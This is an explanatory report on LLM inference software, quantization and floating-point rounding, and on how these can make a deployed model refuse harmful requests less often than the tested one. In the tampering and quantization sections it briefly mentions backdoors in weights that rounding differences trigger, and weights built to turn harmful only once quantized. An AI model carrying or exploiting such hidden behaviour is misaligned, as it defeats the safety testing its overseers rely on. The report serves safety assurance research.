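# The inference software stack and AI safety assurance

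## From model weights to an answer: the software in between

An inference stack is the software that turns a language model's stored weights and a user's prompt into an answer. The weights are the numbers that training produces, usually billions of them. Because they are only data, other programs have to load them onto a graphics processor (GPU), prepare the prompt, do the arithmetic and pick the words. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". Safety assurance here means evidence that the system in use behaves as it did in testing.

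Inference software matters to safety assurance because testers mostly identify a model by its weights, and the same weights can run on many different software systems. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 inference engines, the programs that load a model, schedule requests and generate text. Of these, 121 are libraries that people run on their own machines, 51 are managed platforms and 28 pass requests on to other services. In their experiments, switching engines while keeping the same weights, prompts and decoding settings changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

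### From text to tokens

When someone types a question into a chat service, a short script called a chat template first joins the question to the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any earlier turns. It puts markers between them so that the model can distinguish the speakers. The template normally comes with the model, but some engines apply their own version, so Pape and colleagues ran the template outside the engines to give each one the same text.

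A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a model's vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, is fixed and typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model receives only the integers, so if the template leaves out a marker or the tokenizer splits a word differently, the model receives a different prompt even though the user typed the same text.

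### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

The engine queues the request, and its scheduler decides when to run it. The engine then processes the request in two phases. *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems* (Mo, 2026), a dissertation by one of the leads of the open-source engine vLLM, describes them step by step.

In the prefill phase, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the engine multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling code then uses these scores to choose a token.

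In the decode phase, the engine appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this until a stop marker or a length limit ends the reply. The tokenizer turns the integers back into text, which the service usually streams to the user piece by piece.

To generate each new token, attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. These vectors do not change once computed, so the engine stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Recomputing them for every new token would make decoding very slow, but storing them takes a lot of memory. Mo puts the cache for one request at more than 10 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a context of 16,000 tokens.

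Many requests also begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. Prefix caching lets the engine keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them in later requests. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that vLLM divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each block from its tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. If the cache holds a match, the engine skips the computation for that block. vLLM does this by default, so the amount of computation it does for the same prompt can depend on what other people asked earlier.

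### Batching

A GPU must read the model's weights from memory to produce even one token. Serving one user at a time wastes most of that work, so engines run many requests through the model together, as a batch. The older method, static batching, waits for every request in the batch to finish before starting new ones. In Mo's example, four requests need 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens. The three shorter requests sit idle until the longest finishes, and new requests have to wait. Continuous batching updates the batch at every step, removing finished requests and adding new ones.

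Gordic describes how vLLM lays the requests in a batch end to end in one long sequence and uses masks to confine each request's attention to its own tokens. But the size of the batch, and with it the shape of the matrices the GPU multiplies, depends on traffic that no single user can control or see. Ordinary engines do not guarantee batch invariance, the property that results for a request stay the same whatever else is in the batch.

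### Kernels, compilers and number formats

GPU kernels do the arithmetic. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, across thousands of parallel threads. The explainer *Below Python* estimates that a model of 60 layers easily needs more than 1,000 kernel launches per token. Each launch takes time, as does moving data to and from the GPU's main memory between operations. Programmers therefore write fused kernels, which combine several operations in one launch and keep the intermediate results on the chip. Compilers such as PyTorch's torch.compile do some fusing automatically.

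A fused kernel computes the same formula as the separate kernels it replaces, but it may add numbers in a different order or round at different points. An engine usually has several kernels for the same job and picks one based on the GPU, the batch shape and the number format.

Number formats matter because a computer keeps only so many digits. A floating-point number has a sign bit *S*, some exponent bits *E* and some fraction (mantissa) bits *M*, and its ordinary value is

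$$(-1)^S\,(1+M)\,2^{E-\text{bias}}$$

where the bias is a constant that belongs to the format. More exponent bits give a wider range; more fraction bits give finer steps. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) lists the bit layouts of the floating-point formats below, and the other columns follow from them and from each format's conventions.

| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
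|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| INT4 | a 4-bit integer from −8 to 7 | 7 × scale | depends on scale |

BF16 is the usual format for running language models (*ZipServ*, 2026). It covers the range of FP32 in half the space, but its values are spaced further apart. BF16 rounds 1.003 to 1, for example, while FP16 rounds it to about 1.0029. One computation often mixes formats. The matrix units on recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply BF16 numbers and add up the products in FP32, and a kernel then commonly rounds the total back to BF16.

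INT4 instead stores small integers, which are converted back into usable numbers with a scale factor shared by a block of weights. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) gives the rule: divide by the scale, round to the nearest integer, cut off anything outside the range, and multiply by the scale again. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 3 and comes back as 0.15. A weight of 0.5 would need the integer 10, but the largest available is 7, so it comes back as 0.35. Quantization is the general name for storing or computing a model's numbers in fewer bits.

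### From logits to a chosen token

The logits are raw scores. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a vocabulary of *K* tokens with logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the user or operator sets. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a vocabulary of three words, "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Put 0.5 into the formula and "cat" rises to 0.86 (the paper prints 0.90, an arithmetic slip). At temperature 2 it falls to 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and choosing that token every time is greedy decoding.

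At higher temperatures the sampling code draws at random. Before it draws, it may discard all but the *k* most likely tokens (top-*k*) or keep only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-*p*). Most current engines then use the Gumbel-Max trick, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The code generates a random number *g*ᵢ for each token from the Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the largest value of *z*ᵢ + *T g*ᵢ. This yields exactly the softmax probabilities. If the random numbers are held fixed, a small disturbance in the logits changes the output only if it changes which token has the largest value. Every later token then follows from a different text, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an AI agent one different token can lead to a different search query, code edit or tool call.

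Sampling code can also change the model's token probabilities before drawing from them. For example, if an application requires output in a strict format, the engine sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The final distribution therefore depends on both the model and the choices of whoever configured the engine.

### Who writes the layers, and how often they change

Different organisations write different parts of this software. The division of labour varies, but for a model with public weights it is typically something like the following.

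| Layer | What it does | Who usually writes it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template and tokenizer | turns a conversation into tokens | the model's developer; sometimes the engine's authors or whoever repackages the model | mainly at a model's release, with later fixes |
| Service and routing | accepts requests and sends them to machines | the company running the service | whenever that company chooses |
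| Inference engine, with scheduler, caches and sampling code | runs the model and picks tokens | open-source projects or a provider's own engineers | every two weeks for vLLM |
| Framework and compiler | translates the model's code into GPU work | large open-source projects and chip makers | every few months |
| GPU kernels | do the arithmetic | chip makers, researchers and engine contributors | continually, and with each GPU generation |
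| Settings | fix temperature, length limits, precision and so on | operators, and users for some of them | at any time, even between two requests |

The software in the middle of the table changes quickly. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the vLLM project merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026 alone, about 64 a day. Each release comes as seven Python packages and eleven container images for different processors and driver versions, so a version number does not identify a single program. Mo recounts a larger change in 2025, when vLLM's developers introduced a rewritten core as an experimental option in January, made it the default in March and removed the old core in October.

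An engine's behavior can change even when its own code has not. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday because FlashInfer, a separate library of kernels, had published a new version and vLLM's build had picked it up. The project now pins the exact version of every package in its tests. An operator who installs the engine without pinning those versions can still get a combination of packages that nobody has tested.

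### The tested stack and the deployed stack

The stack on which evaluators test a model is the reference stack. Often it is a plain research setup; Pape and colleagues use Hugging Face's transformers library in this role. The deployed stack is whatever serves the users. To see what a test on one is worth for the other, write *W* for the weights, *x* for the prompt and *S* for the stack, including its settings, its hardware and the state of its batches and caches. The answer *y* is then a draw from a distribution that depends on all three:

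$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid W, x, S)$$

If the random numbers and every numerical detail are also fixed, the draw becomes an ordinary function with one result, as Hydari and Iqbal note, but a public service rarely holds all of that still. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning run into the role of *S* directly, because they generate text with one engine and compute the training updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as an inequality, which in the symbols above becomes

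$$P(y_t\mid W,\,h_t,\,S_{\text{train}})\;\neq\;P(y_t\mid W,\,h_t,\,S_{\text{infer}})$$

where *h*ₜ stands for the prompt and the text so far, *y*ₜ for the next token, and the two versions of *S* for the training engine and the generating engine. Both engines load the same *W*, and they still give the same token different probabilities.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Publishing a hash of the weights therefore fixes *W* but puts no constraint on *S*. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, so for them the hash may not even fix *W*. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the contents of such a copy depend on the original weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration data and the build of the conversion tool, and that the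 file carries its own tokenizer and chat template.

Now take a typical safety measurement, the refusal rate on a set *D* of harmful prompts. Evaluators measure *R*(*S*ref), the rate on the reference stack, and the public gets *R*(*S*dep), the rate on the deployed one. A standard inequality from probability theory limits the gap:

$$|R(S_{\text{ref}})-R(S_{\text{dep}})|\;\le\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid W,x,S_{\text{ref}}),\,P(\cdot\mid W,x,S_{\text{dep}})\big)$$

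TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of answers. If the stacks produce nearly the same distribution on these prompts, the test result carries over. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because two stacks could word every refusal differently and still refuse equally often. The sum covers only the harmful prompts in *D*, because close agreement on arithmetic questions does not bound the difference on requests for dangerous help, where a small change may be much more likely to switch the model between refusing and complying.

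### Drift, error and tampering

Two stacks with the same weights can come apart in three ways, and the evidence needed to rule each one out is different.

Numerical drift comes from differences in rounding, precision and the order of operations. Two stacks can carry out the same instructions correctly and get slightly different numbers. Karvonen and colleagues call this noise benign when it stays within an agreed specification, which covers the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed. Benign here means only that the computation was done properly, so one still has to measure whether the noise affects refusals. Quantization also causes rounding errors, but much coarser ones, and an operator who quantizes without saying so has departed from the specification.

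Error means that the stack computes something other than what its operators intended. The cause may be a bug in a kernel, a wrong chat template or a default setting that nobody noticed. These faults often raise no alert. Luu observes that "accuracy regressions are quiet" because the server keeps returning valid-looking responses. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's service kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Comparing the deployed stack with the reference on enough prompts can catch many errors, if the comparison includes the conditions that trigger them.

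Tampering is a difference that someone introduced on purpose, for example in a software package, a configuration file or the weights themselves. Comparison on ordinary prompts is weaker evidence against it, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Provenance, a verifiable record of where the software came from and how it was built, and attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of which software it is running, help more here. Tampering and drift can still overlap. Pape and colleagues cite security research in which ordinary rounding differences between platforms trigger a hidden behaviour planted in the weights.

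## Quantization: storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization shrinks a model so that it fits on fewer or cheaper GPUs, or on a laptop. Most methods work on a finished model without retraining it, so engineers call them post-training quantization. People who quantize a model usually check that it still does well on ordinary benchmarks, but fewer check whether it still refuses the same requests. Researchers who checked this in 2025 and 2026 found that the answer depends heavily on the model, the format and the number of bits.

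### Rounding to a grid

The rounding rule for INT4 in the previous section needs a scale. A quantizer splits the weights into groups, often of 32 to 128, and sets each group's scale from its largest weight. For *b*-bit integers a common rule is

$$s=\frac{\max_i|w_i|}{2^{\,b-1}-1},\qquad q_i=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\qquad \hat w_i=s\,q_i$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the original weight, *q*ᵢ the stored integer and *ŵ*ᵢ the recovered weight. Some versions add a zero-point, a constant that shifts the grid for groups whose values are not centred on zero.

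For example, the four weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.03 can be stored in 4 bits with a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the integers 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. No weight changes by more than half a step, but the smallest becomes zero. If all four inputs equal 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.52 to 0.50.

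Adding a fifth weight of 2.1 to the same group raises the scale to 0.3. The original four weights then come back as 0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.30, so a single outlier has removed most of their precision. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but more scales must be stored. With one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, 4-bit storage takes 4.125 bits per weight, and a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.6.

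### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

Plain rounding ignores what each weight does in the model. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for 4-bit weights, take this into account by running a small set of sample texts, the calibration data, through the model. The usual aim is to keep each layer's output close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the error as

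$$E=\lVert WX-Q(W)\,Q(X)\rVert_F^2$$

where *W* is the layer's weight matrix, *X* its inputs and *Q* the rounding. The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared differences. GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights and leave *X* alone.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the error as possible on the calibration texts. AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be large, because an error in a weight matters more when the weight multiplies a large number. It scales up the weights for those inputs before rounding and scales down the inputs by the same factor. In the first example, multiplying 0.12 by 4 gives 0.48, which rounds to 0.5. With the input divided by 4, the effective weight is 0.125 instead of 0.1.

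GGUF, a file format used mainly by the engine llama.cpp, can hold weights at many precisions. In names such as Q5_K_M, the number gives the approximate bits per weight, and the last letter indicates how much extra precision the sensitive parts get. The "K" formats group the weights in blocks and quantize each block's scale as well. They do not need calibration data, though some people use it to improve the result.

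### Floating-point formats and the cache

Integer formats have evenly spaced steps, while FP8 has finer steps near zero and coarser ones further out. Recent GPUs can multiply FP8 numbers directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, points out that "FP8" may refer to weights rounded at loading, to the key-value cache or to the arithmetic in the kernels, and that these are not interchangeable.

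The only positive values in 4-bit floating point are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a shared scale. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, uses a more precise scale for each block of 16. A third 4-bit format, NF4, uses sixteen unevenly spaced levels chosen to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights.

An operator can also quantize the key-value cache. The engine rounds the cached vectors while it serves a request. This does not change the weights, so their hash still matches the tested model's hash.

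### When quality holds and refusals fall

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether stable quality scores can justify skipping a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines. The six models come from four families and have up to 7 billion parameters. The quantized formats are GGUF, at levels from mild to severe, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on each combination, and the safety tests included harmful requests from the AdvBench set.

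In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints. Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ lost 68 points and Mistral 7B in GPTQ lost 12. The milder GGUF formats changed refusals little:

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusal rate, by AI judge (points) |
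|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last two columns count refusals differently, which is why the flagged Q3_K_S version shows a change of at most 8.2 points by the judge's count. The two counts sometimes differ widely, by 65 points in one case.

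One independent researcher did this work on small models, using AI judges with no human check. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all nine cases still held. Something besides rounding may also have contributed. Llama 3.2 1B gained about eight points on one quality score after 4-bit compression, which is an unexpected effect of losing precision. The AWQ and GPTQ files are Hugging Face checkpoints, while the GGUF files come from llama.cpp, so differences in the surrounding software could account for part of the gap between formats.

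Kadadekar also found that the damaged versions tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. A screening score built from four such changes in wording flagged all nine cases, plus a borderline one, and put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the score's features and cutoff on the same data, so the score would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

### Larger models, 8-bit formats and reasoning models

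Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection trained for reasoning and agent work, is the largest model with published refusal rates at several precisions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4. Reflection tested its own model, but the results are direct evidence that a large reasoning model can maintain its refusal rate at 4 bits.

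Quantization also preserved safety in some independent tests on smaller models. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, and Gemma 2 9B on 313 forbidden prompts. Neither 8-bit integer nor 4-bit NF4 quantization clearly increased harmful answers in any of the four models. Gemma refused 95.8% of the prompts in BF16 and 96.2% in NF4.

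Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found more damage, though not in every format. On 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% in BF16, 11.0% in AWQ and 19.0% in another 4-bit integer format. With 300 prompts, the sampling error of such a difference is about three points, so either change could be due to chance. In the second 4-bit format, the score on a test of willingness to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance. With a different AI judge and a slightly larger set of the same kind of harmful requests, measured compliance was 35.9% in BF16 and 44.1% at 4 bits, so the choice of judge affects the measured rate far more than quantization does.

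In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, although its accuracy on medical questions held up best of the five models tested. The choice of model affected refusal rates more than precision did, with rates at 16 bits ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% across models.

| Model and measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Source |
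|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% (NVFP4) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Gemma 2 9B, refused | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% (NF4) | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, refused | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% (NF4) | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, refused | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% (NF4) | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, complied | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% (AWQ), 19.0% (INT4) | Agnihotri and colleagues |
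| Qwen3-1.7B, complied | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.2% (AWQ), 77.6% (INT4) | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refused (medical) | 37.3% | – | 30.7% (INT4) | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |

The two rows for Qwen3-1.7B show that the effect of 4-bit quantization on safety depends on the method. The model's safety held up in NF4 and changed only slightly in AWQ, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by 21 points in INT4. Part of that rise is not real help with harmful tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues marked 42% of the INT4 answers as incoherent because they were repetitive and counted 77.6% as compliant, so at least 19.6% must have been both.

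Eight-bit formats do well in the table, but *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of safety at 8 bits when it tested Llama 2 7B with sampling settings chosen to weaken its refusals. At a temperature of 0.95, harmful instructions succeeded 29.8% of the time with the original weights, 35.5% with 8-bit AWQ and 37.1% with 4-bit AWQ. With top-*p* sampling at 0.7, the figures were 25.1%, 39.1% and 42.4%. Testing only with default settings could therefore miss some of the loss.

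Most published work on large models in 4-bit floating point reports only quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, reports that NVFP4 lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points for a model of 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one of 32 billion. Some individual changes were larger; for example, the smaller model's score for following instructions fell from 89.1 in FP8 to 85.4 in NVFP4. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4 lost 3.8 points on arithmetic problems but only 1.3 on a knowledge test. Because losses can differ this much between capabilities, measuring them can't replace testing refusals directly.

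In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) tried to avoid retesting. They compared the probabilities that two versions of Llama 3.1 8B give to the same answers and calculated how far any score between 0 and 1 could differ between them. Their method is related to the total variation bound but gives a tighter range because it also uses the original model's measured score. When only the engine changed, from Hugging Face's library to vLLM, the estimated range for compliance on one test of harmful requests stayed within five points of the original. The ranges for FP8 and 4-bit AWQ were wide. On another test, the AWQ version complied less often than the original, at a rate near the bottom of its range. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest auditing the model again when the range is wide.

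### Rounding the key-value cache

The sharpest collapses come from quantizing the cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights of eleven models at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values. The models ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The main measure is a flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits}}$$

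The flip rate doesn't count prompts that went from answered to refused, so a small value doesn't necessarily mean that the overall refusal rate fell. Such changes are unlikely to offset large values. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 90.3% of the AdvBench prompts it had refused, Mistral 7B on 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B on 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B still refused at 3 bits but flipped on 91.8% at 2 bits. Size helped but didn't guarantee safety. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, was safe at 4 bits, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 flipped on 98.4% at 2 bits.

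The abstract calls such failures silent, which is an accurate description of Mistral 7B's. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, so routine monitoring would have missed the lost refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's failure would have been easy to notice, because its perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher at 6 bits, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

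An ordinary setting in a production engine can cause a smaller effect of the same kind. With vLLM's FP8 cache, Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing 30.3% of the prompts it had otherwise refused in the E5M2 format, which has two fraction bits, and 7.1% in E4M3, which has three. With a simulated cache of evenly spaced 8-bit integers, the figure was 0.2%. All three use eight bits per number, so an operator can't predict from the bit count alone whether a model will keep refusing.

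### Why refusals might be fragile

Wee and colleagues blame the goal that quantizers optimise. Minimising average error in a layer's output does not specifically protect refusals, which may depend on a few tokens in a few situations. To test this, they changed only the goal, with both weights and inputs at 4 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, minimising squared error matched the original outputs most closely but scored 57.2 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. A goal that included safety matched the outputs slightly less closely and scored 60.1. This is good evidence that the goal matters, although the effect is about three points on a test of safety knowledge.

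Xu and colleagues propose a geometric cause. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in a model's internal vectors. If the channels that carry them have small values and share a scale with an outlier, rounding crushes them, as 2.1 crushed 0.12 in the example above. To test this, the researchers found the layer whose cache mattered most for refusals and compared one scale for the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel. They defined

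$$\text{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate with a scale per channel}}{\text{flip rate with one scale per layer}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B the value was 100%, so separate scales removed all the flips at that layer. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 54.5%, which suggests that refusal there partly depends on the outlier channels themselves. The measure also correctly predicted which repair would work on OLMo 2 7B, a model from a family outside the original study. This result supports the account for the cache. The paper's claim that refusal directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the whole representation is weaker, because it assumes that these directions carry far less energy than average.

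The evidence is less favourable for quantized weights. Kadadekar examined 17 checkpoints and found the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in versions that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was also true in versions that quantization had not harmed. The study could have missed a moderate effect because it covered so few checkpoints.

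Prosvirnin and colleagues measured which words a model was primed to produce just before it began to answer. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, rounding the weights to 4 bits barely changed how well words about danger and refusal separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but words signalling compliance shifted towards the harmful prompts. The models' answers were no more harmful, so it is not clear whether this shift is an early warning of unsafe behaviour or a side effect of the rounding.

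Some safety losses may come from extra training instead of rounding. In Chen and colleagues' tests with harmless training data, the success rate of harmful instructions on Llama 2 7B was 0.3% before quantization. After quantization with QLoRA, which also fine-tunes the model, it was 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit model should have been noticeably safer than the 4-bit one. The training data also matters. With AQLM, another 4-bit method that fine-tunes, the rate rose from 18.5% to 77.4% when harmful examples replaced the harmless ones. These losses can occur without an attacker, though other researchers have built weights that become harmful only when someone quantizes them.

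### Restoring safety after quantization

Q-resafe repairs an already quantized model. It gives the original and quantized models the same prompts and trains the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights that a sensitivity score marks as important, and rounds the changes back to the low-precision format. On 4-bit Llama 2 7B, updating the top 60% of weights cut the success rate of harmful instructions from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Updating every weight cut it to 1.6% but took 2.1 GPU-hours. Updating only the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%.

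For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a training-free variant that keeps the important weights at 16 bits. At temperature 0.95, it lowered the success rate from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the original's 29.8%. Keeping more weights at 16 bits reduces the memory saving. At the paper's default of 60%, the average would be 11.2 bits per weight, and most of the saving would be lost.

Wee and colleagues build the repair into quantization itself. Their alignment-aware method compares the quantized model, *p*_Q, with the safety-trained model, *p*_FT, and with the earlier version from before that training, *p*_PT. It minimises

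$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{FT}\,\|\,p_Q\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{PT}\,\|\,p_Q\big)$$

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the model towards its safety-trained version, and the second pushes it away from the untrained one. The first uses only the 500 likeliest tokens, and the second only the 500 on which the two reference models differ most. Without this second restriction, training became unstable at high values of α.

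With 4-bit weights and inputs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method and 62.6 at full precision. On Qwen2-7B, the method beat the best competitor by only 0.3 points. Optimising a 7-billion-parameter model took about 26 minutes instead of 22, but the method requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which not every developer publishes.

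*Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. It adjusts the quantization settings in each layer so that harmful and harmless requests become easier to separate again. This takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU.

For the cache, Xu and colleagues choose a repair for each model after about 35 GPU-minutes of tests. They either keep some layers at 16 bits or give every 64 channels their own scale, and neither option requires training:

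| Model | Cache bits | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | first two layers at 16 bits | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | scale per 64 channels | about 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | scale per 64 channels | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | scale per 64 channels | about 3% |

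A repair that works for one model can do almost nothing for another. A scale per 64 channels left Qwen2.5-7B at 88.2%, and keeping Gemma's first two layers at 16 bits left Gemma at 79.2%. Keeping more layers at 16 bits doesn't always help either, since Qwen2.5-7B did worse with its first four layers at 16 bits than with its first two. An operator therefore has to measure refusals again after each change.

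## Rounding, summation order and batching

Quantization rounds numbers to save memory, but an unquantized model also rounds every time a GPU adds two numbers. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with server load, even between identical requests to the same engine on the same GPU. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change one word of an answer and, as a result, all the text after it.

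### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of digits, so a small number can vanish when a computer adds it to a large one. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 there has no effect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives this example. It also adds eight numbers that should sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

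BF16 has so few digits that the order of addition can change the result even with unremarkable numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

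Kernels usually add in FP32 and round only the total to BF16, so changing the order of addition at first affects only digits that BF16 doesn't keep. But if the total lies near the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, the change can make it round the other way, and the next layer receives an input that differs by a whole BF16 step.

### From a changed logit to a different answer

These differences show up in the logits, but under greedy decoding they don't change the output as long as the same token ranks first. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that token. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar case in Qwen3-8B. At the 280th step, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, the smallest difference BF16 can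 represent at that size, and the top two tokens changed places.

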